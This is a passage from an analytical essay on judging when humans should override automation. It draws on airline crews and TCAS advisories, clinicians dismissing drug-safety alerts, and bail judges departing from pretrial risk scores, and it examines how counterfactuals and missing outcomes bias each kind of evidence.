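The headline ratio assumes that every malfunction would have ended in an accident, which is absurd. But if r is greater than just 1 in 157,000, crews prevented more accidents than they contributed to through error. That seems likely, so Holbrook's broader point is probably right even though his ratio is wrong. The data can't show whether crews prevent twice or a thousand times as many accidents as they contribute to.

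The value of r also depends on what would replace the crew. A computer could probably carry out many of the checklists that pilots use for known faults. It would have more trouble with faults that the designers never foresaw, which the working group found crews had to handle with their own knowledge and skill. Pilots may be weakest in those situations, though. *Solving the brittleness problem* (2026) argues that accidents over the past two decades reveal a "brittle crew response" to opaque and ambiguous situations. Crews could have this weakness despite a high success rate with routine malfunctions.

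### Qantas Flight 72

A single well-investigated case better shows what a crew's intervention can prevent. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 ft with 303 passengers. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008* puts the first sign of trouble at 12:40:28, when the autopilot disconnected and failure messages appeared. One of the three units that supply air and motion data to the aircraft's computers had begun sending false values in short spikes.

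Two minutes later the aircraft suddenly pitched down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) explains in *In-flight upset* (2011) that the flight control computers were responding to spikes in the measured angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls, and the remedy is to lower the nose. The aircraft reached 8.4 degrees nose-down and lost 650 ft before the crew returned it to 37,000 ft. According to FlightGlobal, the false command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers were injured. A second, milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes after the first, and the crew diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, and landed.

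The crew could not have prevented the injuries from the first dive, because the command ended before they could do much about it. But with the autopilot disconnected, somebody then had to bring the aircraft back to its altitude, work through the failures and land it. If the cockpit had been empty, everyone on board would almost certainly have died.

With better software, there might have been nobody for the pilots to save. The ATSB noted in an interim report that the other two data units worked correctly throughout, so computers that ignored the faulty one would not have pushed the nose down. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (2011) reports that Airbus later redesigned the algorithm to prevent a recurrence. The case is therefore good evidence for having a pilot on board an aircraft with an undiscovered software fault, and weaker evidence for having one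 on an aircraft without that fault, though nobody knew of the fault beforehand.

MITRE's *Assessing Resilience Human Variability Within Aviation Safety* (2024) recommends making such judgements more systematic by listing the safety barriers in an event and recording which ones worked. On Flight 72, the computers' filter failed and seat belts could not protect the people who weren't wearing them, but the crew, who were the last barrier, succeeded. By contrast, if a co-pilot corrects a wrongly entered altitude, an air traffic controller or a collision warning might have caught the mistake anyway, so the co-pilot deserves only part of the credit.

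Flight 72 was also the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, according to Australian Aviation. If those flights averaged five hours, there were 5.6 million of them, and at the LOSA rate about 1.1 million had a malfunction. One event in 1.1 million is well below the break-even value of 1 in 157,000. But about seven different faults, each as rare as this one and each fatal without a crew, would together reach it.

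Flight 72 entered the record because people were hurt. The ATSB identified two other occasions when the same kind of unit had sent similar false data without upsetting the aircraft, and neither became well known. A count limited to deaths and destroyed aircraft would also leave out Flight 72.

In *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) selected 14 accidents, including Flight 72, because the pilots had "saved the day". The collection therefore cannot show how often people succeed, and the list of nuclear close calls has the same limitation. They partly make up for this by also comparing similar emergencies that ended differently, including five accidents in which both engines failed.

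### Looking for rescues that nobody reported

Pilots rarely report their own successes. Holbrook and colleagues interviewed pilots and air traffic controllers and found that they saw adapting to routine disturbances as simply doing their job. The researchers therefore also searched recordings of 1,000 flights, half of which had been too fast at 1,000 ft during descent. They used an algorithm to identify earlier conditions that tended to lead to excess speed, then examined flights that had gone through those conditions but still reached 1,000 ft at a safe speed. In some of these flights, they could see what the pilot had done, such as selecting a lower speed in advance.

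This method estimates the counterfactual from other flights instead of from the pilot's or an investigator's imagination, and it requires no accident or report. However, excess speed at 1,000 ft is rarely a disaster, and some of the flights might have slowed down in time without the pilot's action. The recordings also don't show why the pilot acted.

*Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Matthews, 2025) used a small language model to search voluntary safety reports for signs that crews had anticipated, monitored, responded to or learned from a problem. NASA's system holds more than two million of these reports. Communication featured in all four categories. Airline crews mentioned following procedures and checklists more often, while private and other non-airline pilots relied more on problem-solving. This matters for the comparison with automation because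 a written procedure is usually easier to automate than improvisation. But the model can only find behaviour that somebody chose to report, so it cannot supply the missing denominator.

Simulators avoid that problem because the researchers choose the cases. *Human Contributions to Safety Data Testbed Flight Simulation Study* (Fettrow, Stephens and colleagues, 2025) provides data and code from a study of airline pilots and explains how the researchers processed the recordings. Researchers could in principle rerun a fault that a crew handled in a simulator, this time with no response or an automatic one, to measure r directly for that fault. They would still need to know how often the fault occurs in service, and a crew in a simulator expects something to go wrong.

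### When pilots depart from collision-avoidance instructions

The clearest view of pilots disregarding a machine comes from the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which gives airliner pilots exact instructions. If TCAS calculates that another aircraft is coming dangerously close, it issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb or descend. Pilots must follow the advisory even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The best-known cases of pilots disregarding an advisory ended in disaster, above all the mid-air collision over Überlingen in 2002, but radar records every case, whether or not the aircraft collide.

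Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, used radar data covering nine million flight hours to check how pilots responded to advisories. They classified only 38% of advisories as followed. In 58% of cases, pilots either ignored the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. Compliance was markedly better when measured 12 seconds after the advisory, but almost a third of advisories were still not flown correctly. Airbus, citing a Eurocontrol study, puts incorrect responses at more than 40%.

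Many of these departures were probably not deliberate, so they don't count as overrides. A pilot may respond late, climb too gently or misunderstand the instruction. FlightGlobal reports that about half of pilots failed to reach the required vertical speed when told to climb or descend, even though the analysts allowed a generous margin. Up to 22% of responses went the wrong way. Radar shows how the aircraft moved, but not whether the pilot disagreed with the advisory or tried to follow it and did so badly.

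Responses in the wrong direction are the most dangerous because TCAS coordinates its instructions. Suppose two aircraft at the same height are 25 seconds from meeting. TCAS instructs one pilot to climb and the other to descend, each at 1,500 ft a minute, or 25 ft a second. If both pilots take five seconds to respond, each aircraft moves 500 ft and they pass 1,000 ft apart. If the pilot told to climb stays level, they pass 500 ft apart. If that pilot descends as the other does, the aircraft meet at the same height.

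The radar data cannot show how often a departure was justified, and *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* states that the study did not examine pilots' reasons. A pilot may have seen the other aircraft and judged correctly that it would pass safely, or may have been looking at the wrong aircraft. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation behind the study, said it was "not well placed" to determine whether the departures had made flying less safe, though it assumed that any incorrect response might fail to prevent a collision.

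The absence of a collision doesn't prove the pilot right either, since the other aircraft may have moved out of the way. But analysts could use the radar tracks to estimate how far apart the two aircraft would have passed if the pilot had obeyed the automated instruction. This estimate would be much more reliable than one about a malfunction, because it depends mainly on speed, height and time. Analysts would still have to assume that the other pilot would have flown the same way.

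Even this record is incomplete, because the compliance rate covers only pilots who received instructions from the system. The Eurocontrol study found an average of 50 aircraft a day that had flown for longer than the rules allow in a mode that gives traffic warnings but no instructions. Their pilots had effectively rejected or lost the system's advice in advance, but this does not lower the compliance rate.

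Airbus offers a function that helps crews follow advisories through the autopilot or the guidance on their displays. When the autopilot flies the manoeuvre, a pilot who disagrees has to take over, and the flight recorder will capture the takeover. Airlines could then tell deliberate overrides from slow or clumsy responses and ask the pilots who took over for their reasons.

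## Drug-safety alerts and expert review of overrides

Hospitals already log overrides of drug-safety alerts, much as airlines could log autopilot takeovers. When a clinician orders a drug on a computer, software checks the order against the patient's record and shows an alert if it finds a listed allergy, a risky combination with another drug, or a dose that looks wrong for the patient's age or kidney function. The clinician can change the order or override the alert, often by picking a reason from a menu, such as "will monitor" or "patient tolerated before". The system stores the override whatever happens next, so the log includes overrides that had no effect on the patient.

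Researchers can draw a sample of overrides and ask pharmacists or doctors to judge each one. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overridden alerts. Across these studies, clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts, and reviewers judged 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate.

Even a complete log can misclassify what clinicians did. HealthExec's *JAMIA* describes a study by McCoy and colleagues in which clinicians at first overrode 400 of 487 alerts, but changed or stopped 228 of the 487 drugs within 24 hours. At most 87 of those changes involved alerts they had not overridden, so at least 141 overrides were followed by a change. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite error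 at an emergency department in Seoul, where many doctors dropped an order after an alert and then entered it again. When the team counted an order repeated within 48 hours as an override, the override rate was 93%, compared with 62% in their earlier study, which relied on the log alone. A new drug database and the team's choice of frequently overridden alerts may explain some of the difference.

### How reviewers judged the overrides

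In a 2018 study, Nanji and colleagues examined three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode 73% of the alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers judged about 60% of all sampled overrides appropriate. That share was 98% for duplicate drugs, 96.5% for allergies and 62% for interactions, but only 2% for advice to switch drugs because of poor kidney function.

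Wong and colleagues studied six intensive care units at a Boston hospital, where the software showed 24,231 alerts of five types over ten months. Clinicians overrode 88.5% of them. Two pharmacists judged 2,448 of the overrides against criteria written for each type of alert and found 81.6% appropriate. If a patient had received the drug, other reviewers then searched the patient's chart for adverse drug events, meaning injuries from the use of a drug.

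| Alert type | Share overridden | Overrides reviewed | Judged appropriate | Injuries per 100 appropriate overrides | Injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 91.9% | 1,806 | 82.0% | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 303 | 87.5% | 0 | 30.8 |
| Allergy | 83.6% | 277 | 83.4% | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| Dose | 96.8% | 41 | 43.9% | 11.1 | 17.6 |
| Unsuitable for older patients | 2.3% | 21 | 14.3% | 0 | 11.1 |

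Poly and colleagues repeat the study's figures of 16.5 injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. These are unweighted averages of the five rates in each column of its table, so the 21 overrides in the last row count as much as the 1,806 in the first. Drug interactions made up about three-quarters of the sample, so their rates of 11.4 and 2.0, still a ratio of nearly six to one, are a better guide.

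The reviewers in both studies agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.96 in Nanji and colleagues' study and 0.89 in Wong and colleagues'. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 if reviewers agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. High agreement means the reviewers applied the criteria in the same way, but they could still share a mistake if the criteria were wrong.

Approval rates also depend on which overrides reviewers examine. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that reviewers approved 68% of 496 interaction overrides in primary care, all by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. In another intensive care study, reviewers looked only at overrides for which the clinician gave "inaccurate warning" as the reason. They approved none of the 15 interaction overrides, compared with 82% in Wong and colleagues' broader sample.

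### Careless doctors or poor alerts

A high override rate could mean that clinicians ignore good advice or that the software gives bad advice. The Boston hospital's kidney alerts show how much the software matters. Wong and colleagues studied alerts from 2009 to 2011, when the hospital used software its own staff had built and tuned, and reviewers judged only 27% of kidney overrides appropriate. By 2016 the hospital had switched to a commercial system, and reviewers judged 87.5% appropriate. About half of the later kidney overrides concerned electrolytes such as potassium, for which the old system had no active alerts. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that doctors had become more careful, since the new software gave them more warnings that deserved to be dismissed.

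The two explanations can also both be true. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 allergy alerts at an Alabama hospital in 2023, of which clinicians overrode 98.9%. Fewer than 10% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and in 70% of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before, so many of the alerts were probably false. But clinicians who read the alerts carefully would presumably override more often when the patient had already taken the drug, and the override rate was nearly the same whether the patient had (98.9%) or had not (98.8%). For life-threatening reactions it was 98.5%. Physicians told the researchers that they often expect an alert to be false and select a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default.

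*Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* defines alert fatigue as a mental state that results when alerts take up too much time and mental energy. Clinicians in this state may dismiss relevant and irrelevant alerts alike.

Clinicians respond differently to rarer, more specific alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, but only 4% for those who hadn't. These clinicians were evidently taking the patient's history into account, though past use doesn't prove that a drug is safe.

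When most alerts are wrong, the share of overrides that reviewers approve is weak evidence of how good clinicians' judgement is. Park and colleagues reviewed both accepted and overridden alerts, so their data can be used to check that judgement. The 382 alerts they reviewed were for 20 medications whose alerts doctors frequently overrode.

| | Doctor overrode | Doctor accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Alert relevant to the patient | 15 (inappropriate) | 13 (appropriate) |
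| Alert irrelevant | 340 (appropriate) | 8 (inappropriate) |

The reviewers could not decide whether the doctor had responded well to six other irrelevant alerts. Doctors responded appropriately to 353 alerts in total. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have done about as well, with between 348 and 354 appropriate responses. The doctors were clearly more selective than that, because they overrode 98% of the irrelevant alerts in the table and only 54% of the relevant ones. This is hard to see in the total because 8 mistaken acceptances partly offset the 13 correct ones. Whether the correct acceptances were worth the mistaken ones depends on how much harm each mistake could do, which the count does not measure.

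These verdicts are also less reliable than those in the 2018 studies. Agreement between reviewers, measured by kappa, was 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 on whether the doctor had responded well. The second figure is low partly because the reviewers judged most responses appropriate. Two reviewers who each called 92% of responses appropriate at random would agree about 85% of the time, so a few disagreements are enough to make kappa low.

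### What would have happened to the patient

An override that reviewers judge inappropriate by their criteria may not have harmed the patient. Wong and colleagues' comparison of injury rates shows which overrides were riskier, but it includes only patients who received the drug. Without patients whose clinicians obeyed the alert, it can't show how many injuries obeying would have prevented.

For 52 of the 56 injuries, the reviewers thought something other than the drug might have been responsible. They also counted a QT interval above 500 milliseconds as an injury. The QT interval is a measurement of the heart's electrical cycle. A long one raises the risk of a dangerous rhythm, but many patients who have one feel no symptoms.

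The only life-threatening case shows how hard it can be to judge what would have happened without the override. A patient arrived with a QT interval of 535 milliseconds, already above the limit. A clinician overrode an alert about starting trazodone with ritonavir, which the patient took at home. The patient was also receiving quetiapine for agitation. The patient's heart stopped, and the patient died a few days later. Obeying the alert would have removed only one of several possible causes, so nobody can tell whether the patient would have lived.

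The absence of an injury is weak evidence that an override was appropriate. Reviewers found no injury after about 89% of the inappropriate interaction overrides in which the patient received the drug. Those patients may have been lucky, or the criteria for judging an override inappropriate may have been too strict. Wong and colleagues followed patients only until they left hospital, which was too soon to see the muscle damage that some interactions with cholesterol drugs can cause. In a third of all the overrides, the patient never received the drug, so the override could not have caused a drug injury.

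To estimate the harm from overriding, a researcher would have to subtract the risk of the alternative. If patients given another drug would have suffered 5 injuries per 100, the inappropriate interaction overrides would have caused 6.4 extra injuries per 100, not 11.4. If the alternative was to leave a serious infection untreated, overriding might have been safer.

Reviewers who know that a patient was hurt may also judge the override more harshly, as the experiments on outcome bias suggest. Wong and colleagues guarded against one form of this bias by hiding the verdict on the override from the people who judged the injuries, but they describe no such precaution for the pharmacists who judged the overrides. Fixed criteria leave less room for bias, but if the pharmacists were stricter when they saw an injury in the chart, part of the sixfold difference came from the review itself.

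Pharmacists who check overrides as part of their daily work have less opportunity for hindsight. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 88% of them. Pharmacists recommended a change after 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79% of those recommendations. Reviewers in Boston called 18% of interaction overrides inappropriate. The 3.2% and 18% figures measure different things, because pharmacists may let a doubtful order pass if it does not seem worth a telephone call.

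### When clinicians obey

Most of these studies reviewed only overrides, so they could not find wrongly accepted alerts, such as the eight irrelevant ones that doctors in Seoul accepted. A patient whose clinician follows a wrong alert may go without a drug they need.

A trial that made overriding harder revealed this kind of harm. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to standard practice or to a "nearly hard stop" when they ordered warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that makes it more likely to cause bleeding. According to Penn Medicine, the stop blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. Clinicians did not reorder the drug after 57% of 194 alerts in the hard-stop group, compared with 14% of 148 in the standard-practice group.

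The university's review board ended the trial early because four patients in the hard-stop group had received a drug they needed late. Clinicians in that group complied with 111 of the 194 alerts, compared with about 26 if they had complied at the other group's rate. The hard stop therefore produced about 85 extra compliant responses, with one known delay for every 21 of them. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four patients was harmed, but Strom said in Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* that the stop "actually hurt people". The trial's main result was a change in prescribing, so it does not show whether the prevented bleeding outweighed the delays.

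Larger comparisons have not settled whether interaction alerts prevent injuries. Across eight studies with a total of 43,413 patients, the alerts changed prescribing modestly. The odds of a harmful interaction were 14% lower with alerts, but the margin of error ran from 44% lower to 34% higher.

A recent study of an AI system tracked accepted alerts as well as overridden ones. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had a language model screen 213 prescriptions before two junior pharmacists reviewed them. Senior pharmacists who had not seen the results judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate. The model flagged all 62, plus 15 appropriate ones. The junior pharmacists dismissed 10 of the 15 false alarms and accepted the other 5, and they wrongly rejected one correct flag. A log of overrides would show 11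 decisions, 10 of them right, but it would omit the 5 false alarms they wrongly accepted.

The model still helped the junior pharmacists, who found 34 of the 62 problems without it and 61 with it. But none of the prescriptions contained a serious drug interaction, so the study does not show how the model would handle the alerts that clinicians override most.

### The cost of alerts and the risk of filtering them

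An alert takes up a clinician's time even when the clinician is right to dismiss it. In Alabama, clinicians dismissed about 94 allergy alerts for each one they accepted. If each dismissal took ten seconds, clinicians spent about 16 minutes dismissing alerts for each one they accepted. Any harm from real warnings they had stopped reading would be in addition to this lost time.

Showing fewer alerts can make care safer. In nine Dutch intensive care units, researchers randomised the order in which the units began to show alerts only for high-risk drug interactions. Among 9,887 patients, the change led to 12% fewer high-risk combinations being given. Four of the units had no interaction alerts before the study, so the improvement did not come only from showing fewer alerts.

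AI systems can raise far fewer alerts than rule-based ones. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that Sheba Medical Center in Israel got about 100 times fewer alerts from MedAware, a machine-learning system, than from its older rules, and that the alerts were five times more relevant. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* reports that clinicians accepted 57% of alerts from MedGuard, a similar system that flagged only 2.3% of prescriptions. This high acceptance rate is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous prescriptions passed without an alert.

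Some filters learn from past overrides which alerts to hide, and *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes using overrides to train clinical AI more generally. Training on overrides works only if they reflect judgement. A filter trained on the Alabama log would learn that clinicians nearly always dismiss warnings of life-threatening reactions, and might hide them. Clinicians would then never see those warnings, so there would be no overrides to review. *Beyond Human Error* therefore calls for trials to confirm that filtered alerts are as safe as unfiltered ones. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the field and found only two studies that had put such alerts into hospital practice, and none that had tested a system on data from outside the hospitals where it was developed.

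Researchers can find the missing cases by reviewing every prescription, with or without an alert. Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, did this for 1,880 blood thinner prescriptions at three Korean hospitals, two of which had not helped develop the system. Pharmacists found 120 prescriptions that needed correction. The system had flagged all of them, along with about 400 that didn't. Catching all 120 is reassuring, but a system that missed one error in 40 would still have about a 5% chance of doing so.

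## Bail judges who override risk scores

When a bail judge overrides a risk score to keep someone in jail, reviewers can't observe what that person would have done if released, just as they can't observe whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid. Overrides of drug alerts are easier to check because the patient usually takes the drug, and reviewers can look for an injury.

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides, often in minutes, whether the defendant may go free until trial and on what conditions. The main worries are that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime, which researchers call pretrial misconduct. Many courts give the judge a risk score. Typically, software adds up points for factors such as age, past convictions and missed court dates, and a cut-off turns the total into a recommendation. Judges can override the recommendation. A lenient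 override releases someone the software would detain, and a harsh override detains someone it would release.

### Visible and invisible errors

Let Y be 1 if a defendant would commit misconduct while free and 0 if not, and let D be 1 if the judge releases the defendant and 0 if not. Court files contain only D × Y, which is 0 after every harsh override, whatever Y is. A judge can therefore needlessly jail a hundred people without any of those mistakes appearing in the files, while a judge who releases a hundred people may end up in the newspapers if one of them kills someone.

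Judges who fear blame have a reason to detain, especially when the software recommends it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little throughout. Public scrutiny thus discouraged overrides that could embarrass a judge, apparently without improving the decisions.

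A recommendation to release can protect a judge in the same way. In June 2011 Kentucky began recommending against money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk levels. The state had not changed how it calculated risk, and judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. Albright estimates in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025) that the recommendations themselves increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation shares the blame for a bad outcome with whoever designed it.

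### Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, scored overrides despite the missing outcomes. Their study, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The software recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release. Because the software recommended release so much more often, slightly more than half of the overrides were decisions to detain someone it would have released, which left no outcome to observe.

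Without further information about how detained defendants would have behaved if released, we can't tell how many judges did worse than the algorithm. The share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, where the two extremes come from assuming that all of these defendants would have behaved well or that all would have behaved badly.

Angelova and colleagues had to separate skill from strictness to narrow this range. A judge may override the software only because she wants to release fewer people, which usually leads to less misconduct. They therefore compared each judge with a hypothetical algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, starting with those who have the lowest risk scores. Because the release rates match, any difference in misconduct comes from which defendants are released.

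Judges detained some of the defendants the algorithm would have released, so how those defendants would have behaved if released has to be estimated. The court sits day and night with rotating judges, so which judge a defendant gets depends on the time of arrest and is otherwise close to random. Every judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants, and the most lenient judges release some people whom stricter judges would have detained. The behavior of those people shows how similar defendants detained by stricter judges would probably have behaved.

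A small invented example shows the steps. Two judges each hear 1,250 cases, of which 1,000 have low scores and 250 have high scores.

| | Judge A | Judge B | If all were released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-score defendants released | 800 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Misconduct among them | 80 (10%) | 99 (11%) | 120 (12%), extrapolated |

As the release rate rises from 80% to 90%, the misconduct rate rises from 10% to 11%. Extending the line to a 100% release rate gives 12%, so if an algorithm released all 1,000 low-score defendants, there would be about 120 cases of misconduct.

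Judge A also releases 200 high-score defendants, and 60 of them commit misconduct. In total, 140 of the 1,000 defendants she releases commit misconduct, or 14%. The algorithm would also release 1,000 defendants, and 12% of them would commit misconduct, so her overrides raise the rate by 2 percentage points. An analyst who looked only at the low-score defendants whom the two judges released would put the algorithm's rate at 10.5% (179 out of 1,700) and overstate that increase.

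Judge A in effect exchanged 200 low-score defendants, whom she detained, for 200 high-score defendants, whom she released. Of those she detained, 40 would have committed misconduct (120 − 80), while 60 of the high-score defendants she released did. Her harsh overrides had some basis, because the people she detained were twice as risky as the low-score defendants she released. She did worse than the algorithm because the high-score defendants she released were even riskier than the people she detained.

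Angelova and colleagues had 62 judges, so they could fit a line through many points. They repeated the extrapolation at a range of score cut-offs to match each judge's release rate, then estimated what share of judges did better or worse than the algorithm, allowing for chance in each judge's results. The method assumes that the line continues up to a release rate of 100% and that all the judges are trying to prevent misconduct. The second assumption is reasonable in this city, where the law forbids bail judges from pursuing any other goal.

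### How the judges' overrides turned out

Angelova and colleagues estimate that judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. They also estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

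The published averages allow a rough comparison between the defendants judges detained against the software's recommendation and those they released against it. The misconduct rates for detained defendants follow from extrapolations, which put overall misconduct at 13.8% if judges had released everyone the software recommended for release, and at 14.7% if they had released everyone.

| Defendants | Share of cases | Misconduct if free |
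|---|---|---|
| Software and judge both release | 74% | 14% |
| Harsh override | 10% | about 9% (inferred) |
| Lenient override | 8% | 29% |
| Software and judge both detain | 7% | about 8% (inferred) |

On these figures, the judges jailed people of whom 9% would have committed misconduct if released, and released others of whom 29% did. But the inferred rates are hard to believe, because they imply that the defendants in jail were safer than those the judges released, and that among defendants with the highest scores, judges tended to detain the safest.

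Sampling error could explain this. The estimated overall rate of 14.7% has a standard error of 1 point. Because only 17% of defendants stayed in jail, a 1-point error in the overall rate becomes an error of about 6 points in the rate for jailed defendants. If the true overall rate were 15.9%, the same as the rate among released defendants, the judges' choices would look no worse than random. The claim that most judges would have done better by flipping a coin is therefore shaky, and its own standard error of 14 points is another reason to doubt it.

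The finding that judges did worse than the algorithm is more robust. For the two to perform about equally, the defendants whom judges jailed by harsh override would have to be about as risky as those they released by lenient override, whose misconduct rate was 29%. The misconduct rate for everyone recommended for release would then be about 16%, three standard errors above the estimate of 13.8%. When Angelova and colleagues extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and used best and worst cases for the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Results were similar when they counted only violent crimes or weighted each offence by its social cost.

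The estimate that 10% of judges do better than the algorithm has a standard error of 6 points, so the true share could be anything from none to about a fifth. The differences between judges do seem to be real, however. When a judge's misconduct rate was predicted from the first half of the cases to be 1 point above the algorithm's, it was, on average, 0.69 points above it in the second half.

### What set the better judges apart

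Angelova and colleagues called a judge low-skill if there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm, and called the rest high-skill. The high-skill group therefore includes some judges who probably did worse than the algorithm too. On average, the high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it.

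The two groups overrode the software about equally often, for defendants with similar scores and criminal histories, so an audit of override rates would not have distinguished them. Experience, political party and a law degree made no detectable difference to which group a judge was in. Only a background in police work did, with former officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

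The groups differed in how they used information that the software ignored. Low-skill judges were especially reluctant to release people without a telephone number or with an address in another state, although neither fact predicts risk well. They were more willing than high-skill judges to release people whose files contained warnings that predicted misconduct, such as a threat to others. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, low-skill judges gave more weight to demographic factors, especially race, while high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money.

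High-skill judges also more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions, while low-skill judges more often required money. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, some high-skill judges may have been no better at predicting which defendants were safe to release, only better at keeping the people they released out of trouble. An algorithm that only recommends release or detention cannot impose these conditions, so comparing it with these judges may mistake the effect of supervision or treatment for better prediction.

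Angelova and colleagues also tested how judges react to hearing a shocking case, in which a defendant was arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime while free before trial. Usually a different judge had released that defendant, and the case gives almost no information about the next one. Over the next four shifts, judges' release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.4 percentage points lower, and then it returned to normal. The drop was mainly among defendants the software rated low-risk. Release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and hardly at all for white ones. Misconduct among released defendants barely changed.

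The drop was 5.6 points among low-skill judges, while high-skill judges showed no drop. Each estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the difference between the groups is suggestive but not conclusive. The episode shows how a visible error can lead to others that go unrecorded. The violent arrest is recorded as a result of leniency, but there is no record of which people then stayed in jail for no good reason.

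### The trial in Dane County

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had different results. The county ran the trial for two and a half years and gave the court a risk score for half of the eligible defendants (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). The score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses age and eight facts about criminal history and current charges to predict missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. A formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise without payment. The court official, whom Ben-Michael and colleagues call the judge, can disagree with the recommendation.

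PBS Wisconsin described one hearing at which the prosecution wanted $300 in cash and the defence wanted a signature bond. Asmus, who was presiding, said, "I think it's a close call," and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment." We can't tell from the record of that hearing what Asmus would have done without the score. Withholding the score in randomly chosen cases shows how it affects decisions across the group as a whole.

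Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, from about 40% of the cases in the trial. They could calculate the score's recommendation even when the judge did not see it.

| | Score withheld (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge chooses signature bond, score cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chooses cash bail, score signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
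| Both choose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

The judge disagreed with the score in 30.1% of cases without seeing it and in 24.5% after seeing it. Only the second figure is an override rate. The 5.6-point difference measures how far the score moved decisions towards its recommendations, which cannot be measured from an ordinary log of overrides.

To find out whether the changed decisions were better, Ben-Michael and colleagues looked at two kinds of error. The first is giving a signature bond to someone who is then arrested again, which can be observed. The second is requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody can observe this second error directly, but random assignment makes it possible to compare how often it happens with and without the score. The two halves of the trial contain about the same share of people who would have stayed out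 of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to fewer of these people when the score is available, more of them must have received cash bail.

In an invented example, each half has 1,000 cases. Without the score, the judge gives signature bonds to 750 people, of whom 170 have a new arrest and 580 do not. With the score, the judge gives them to 740 people, of whom 165 have a new arrest and 575 do not. Visible errors fall by five, but so does the number of harmless people with signature bonds. Needless cash bail therefore rises by five, and the total number of errors stays the same. Calculating these changes doesn't require knowing how many needless bail orders there were without the score.

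In the real data, the judge agreed with the score more often after seeing it, but showing it made no statistically significant difference to either error or to their total.

### Bounding the score without the judge

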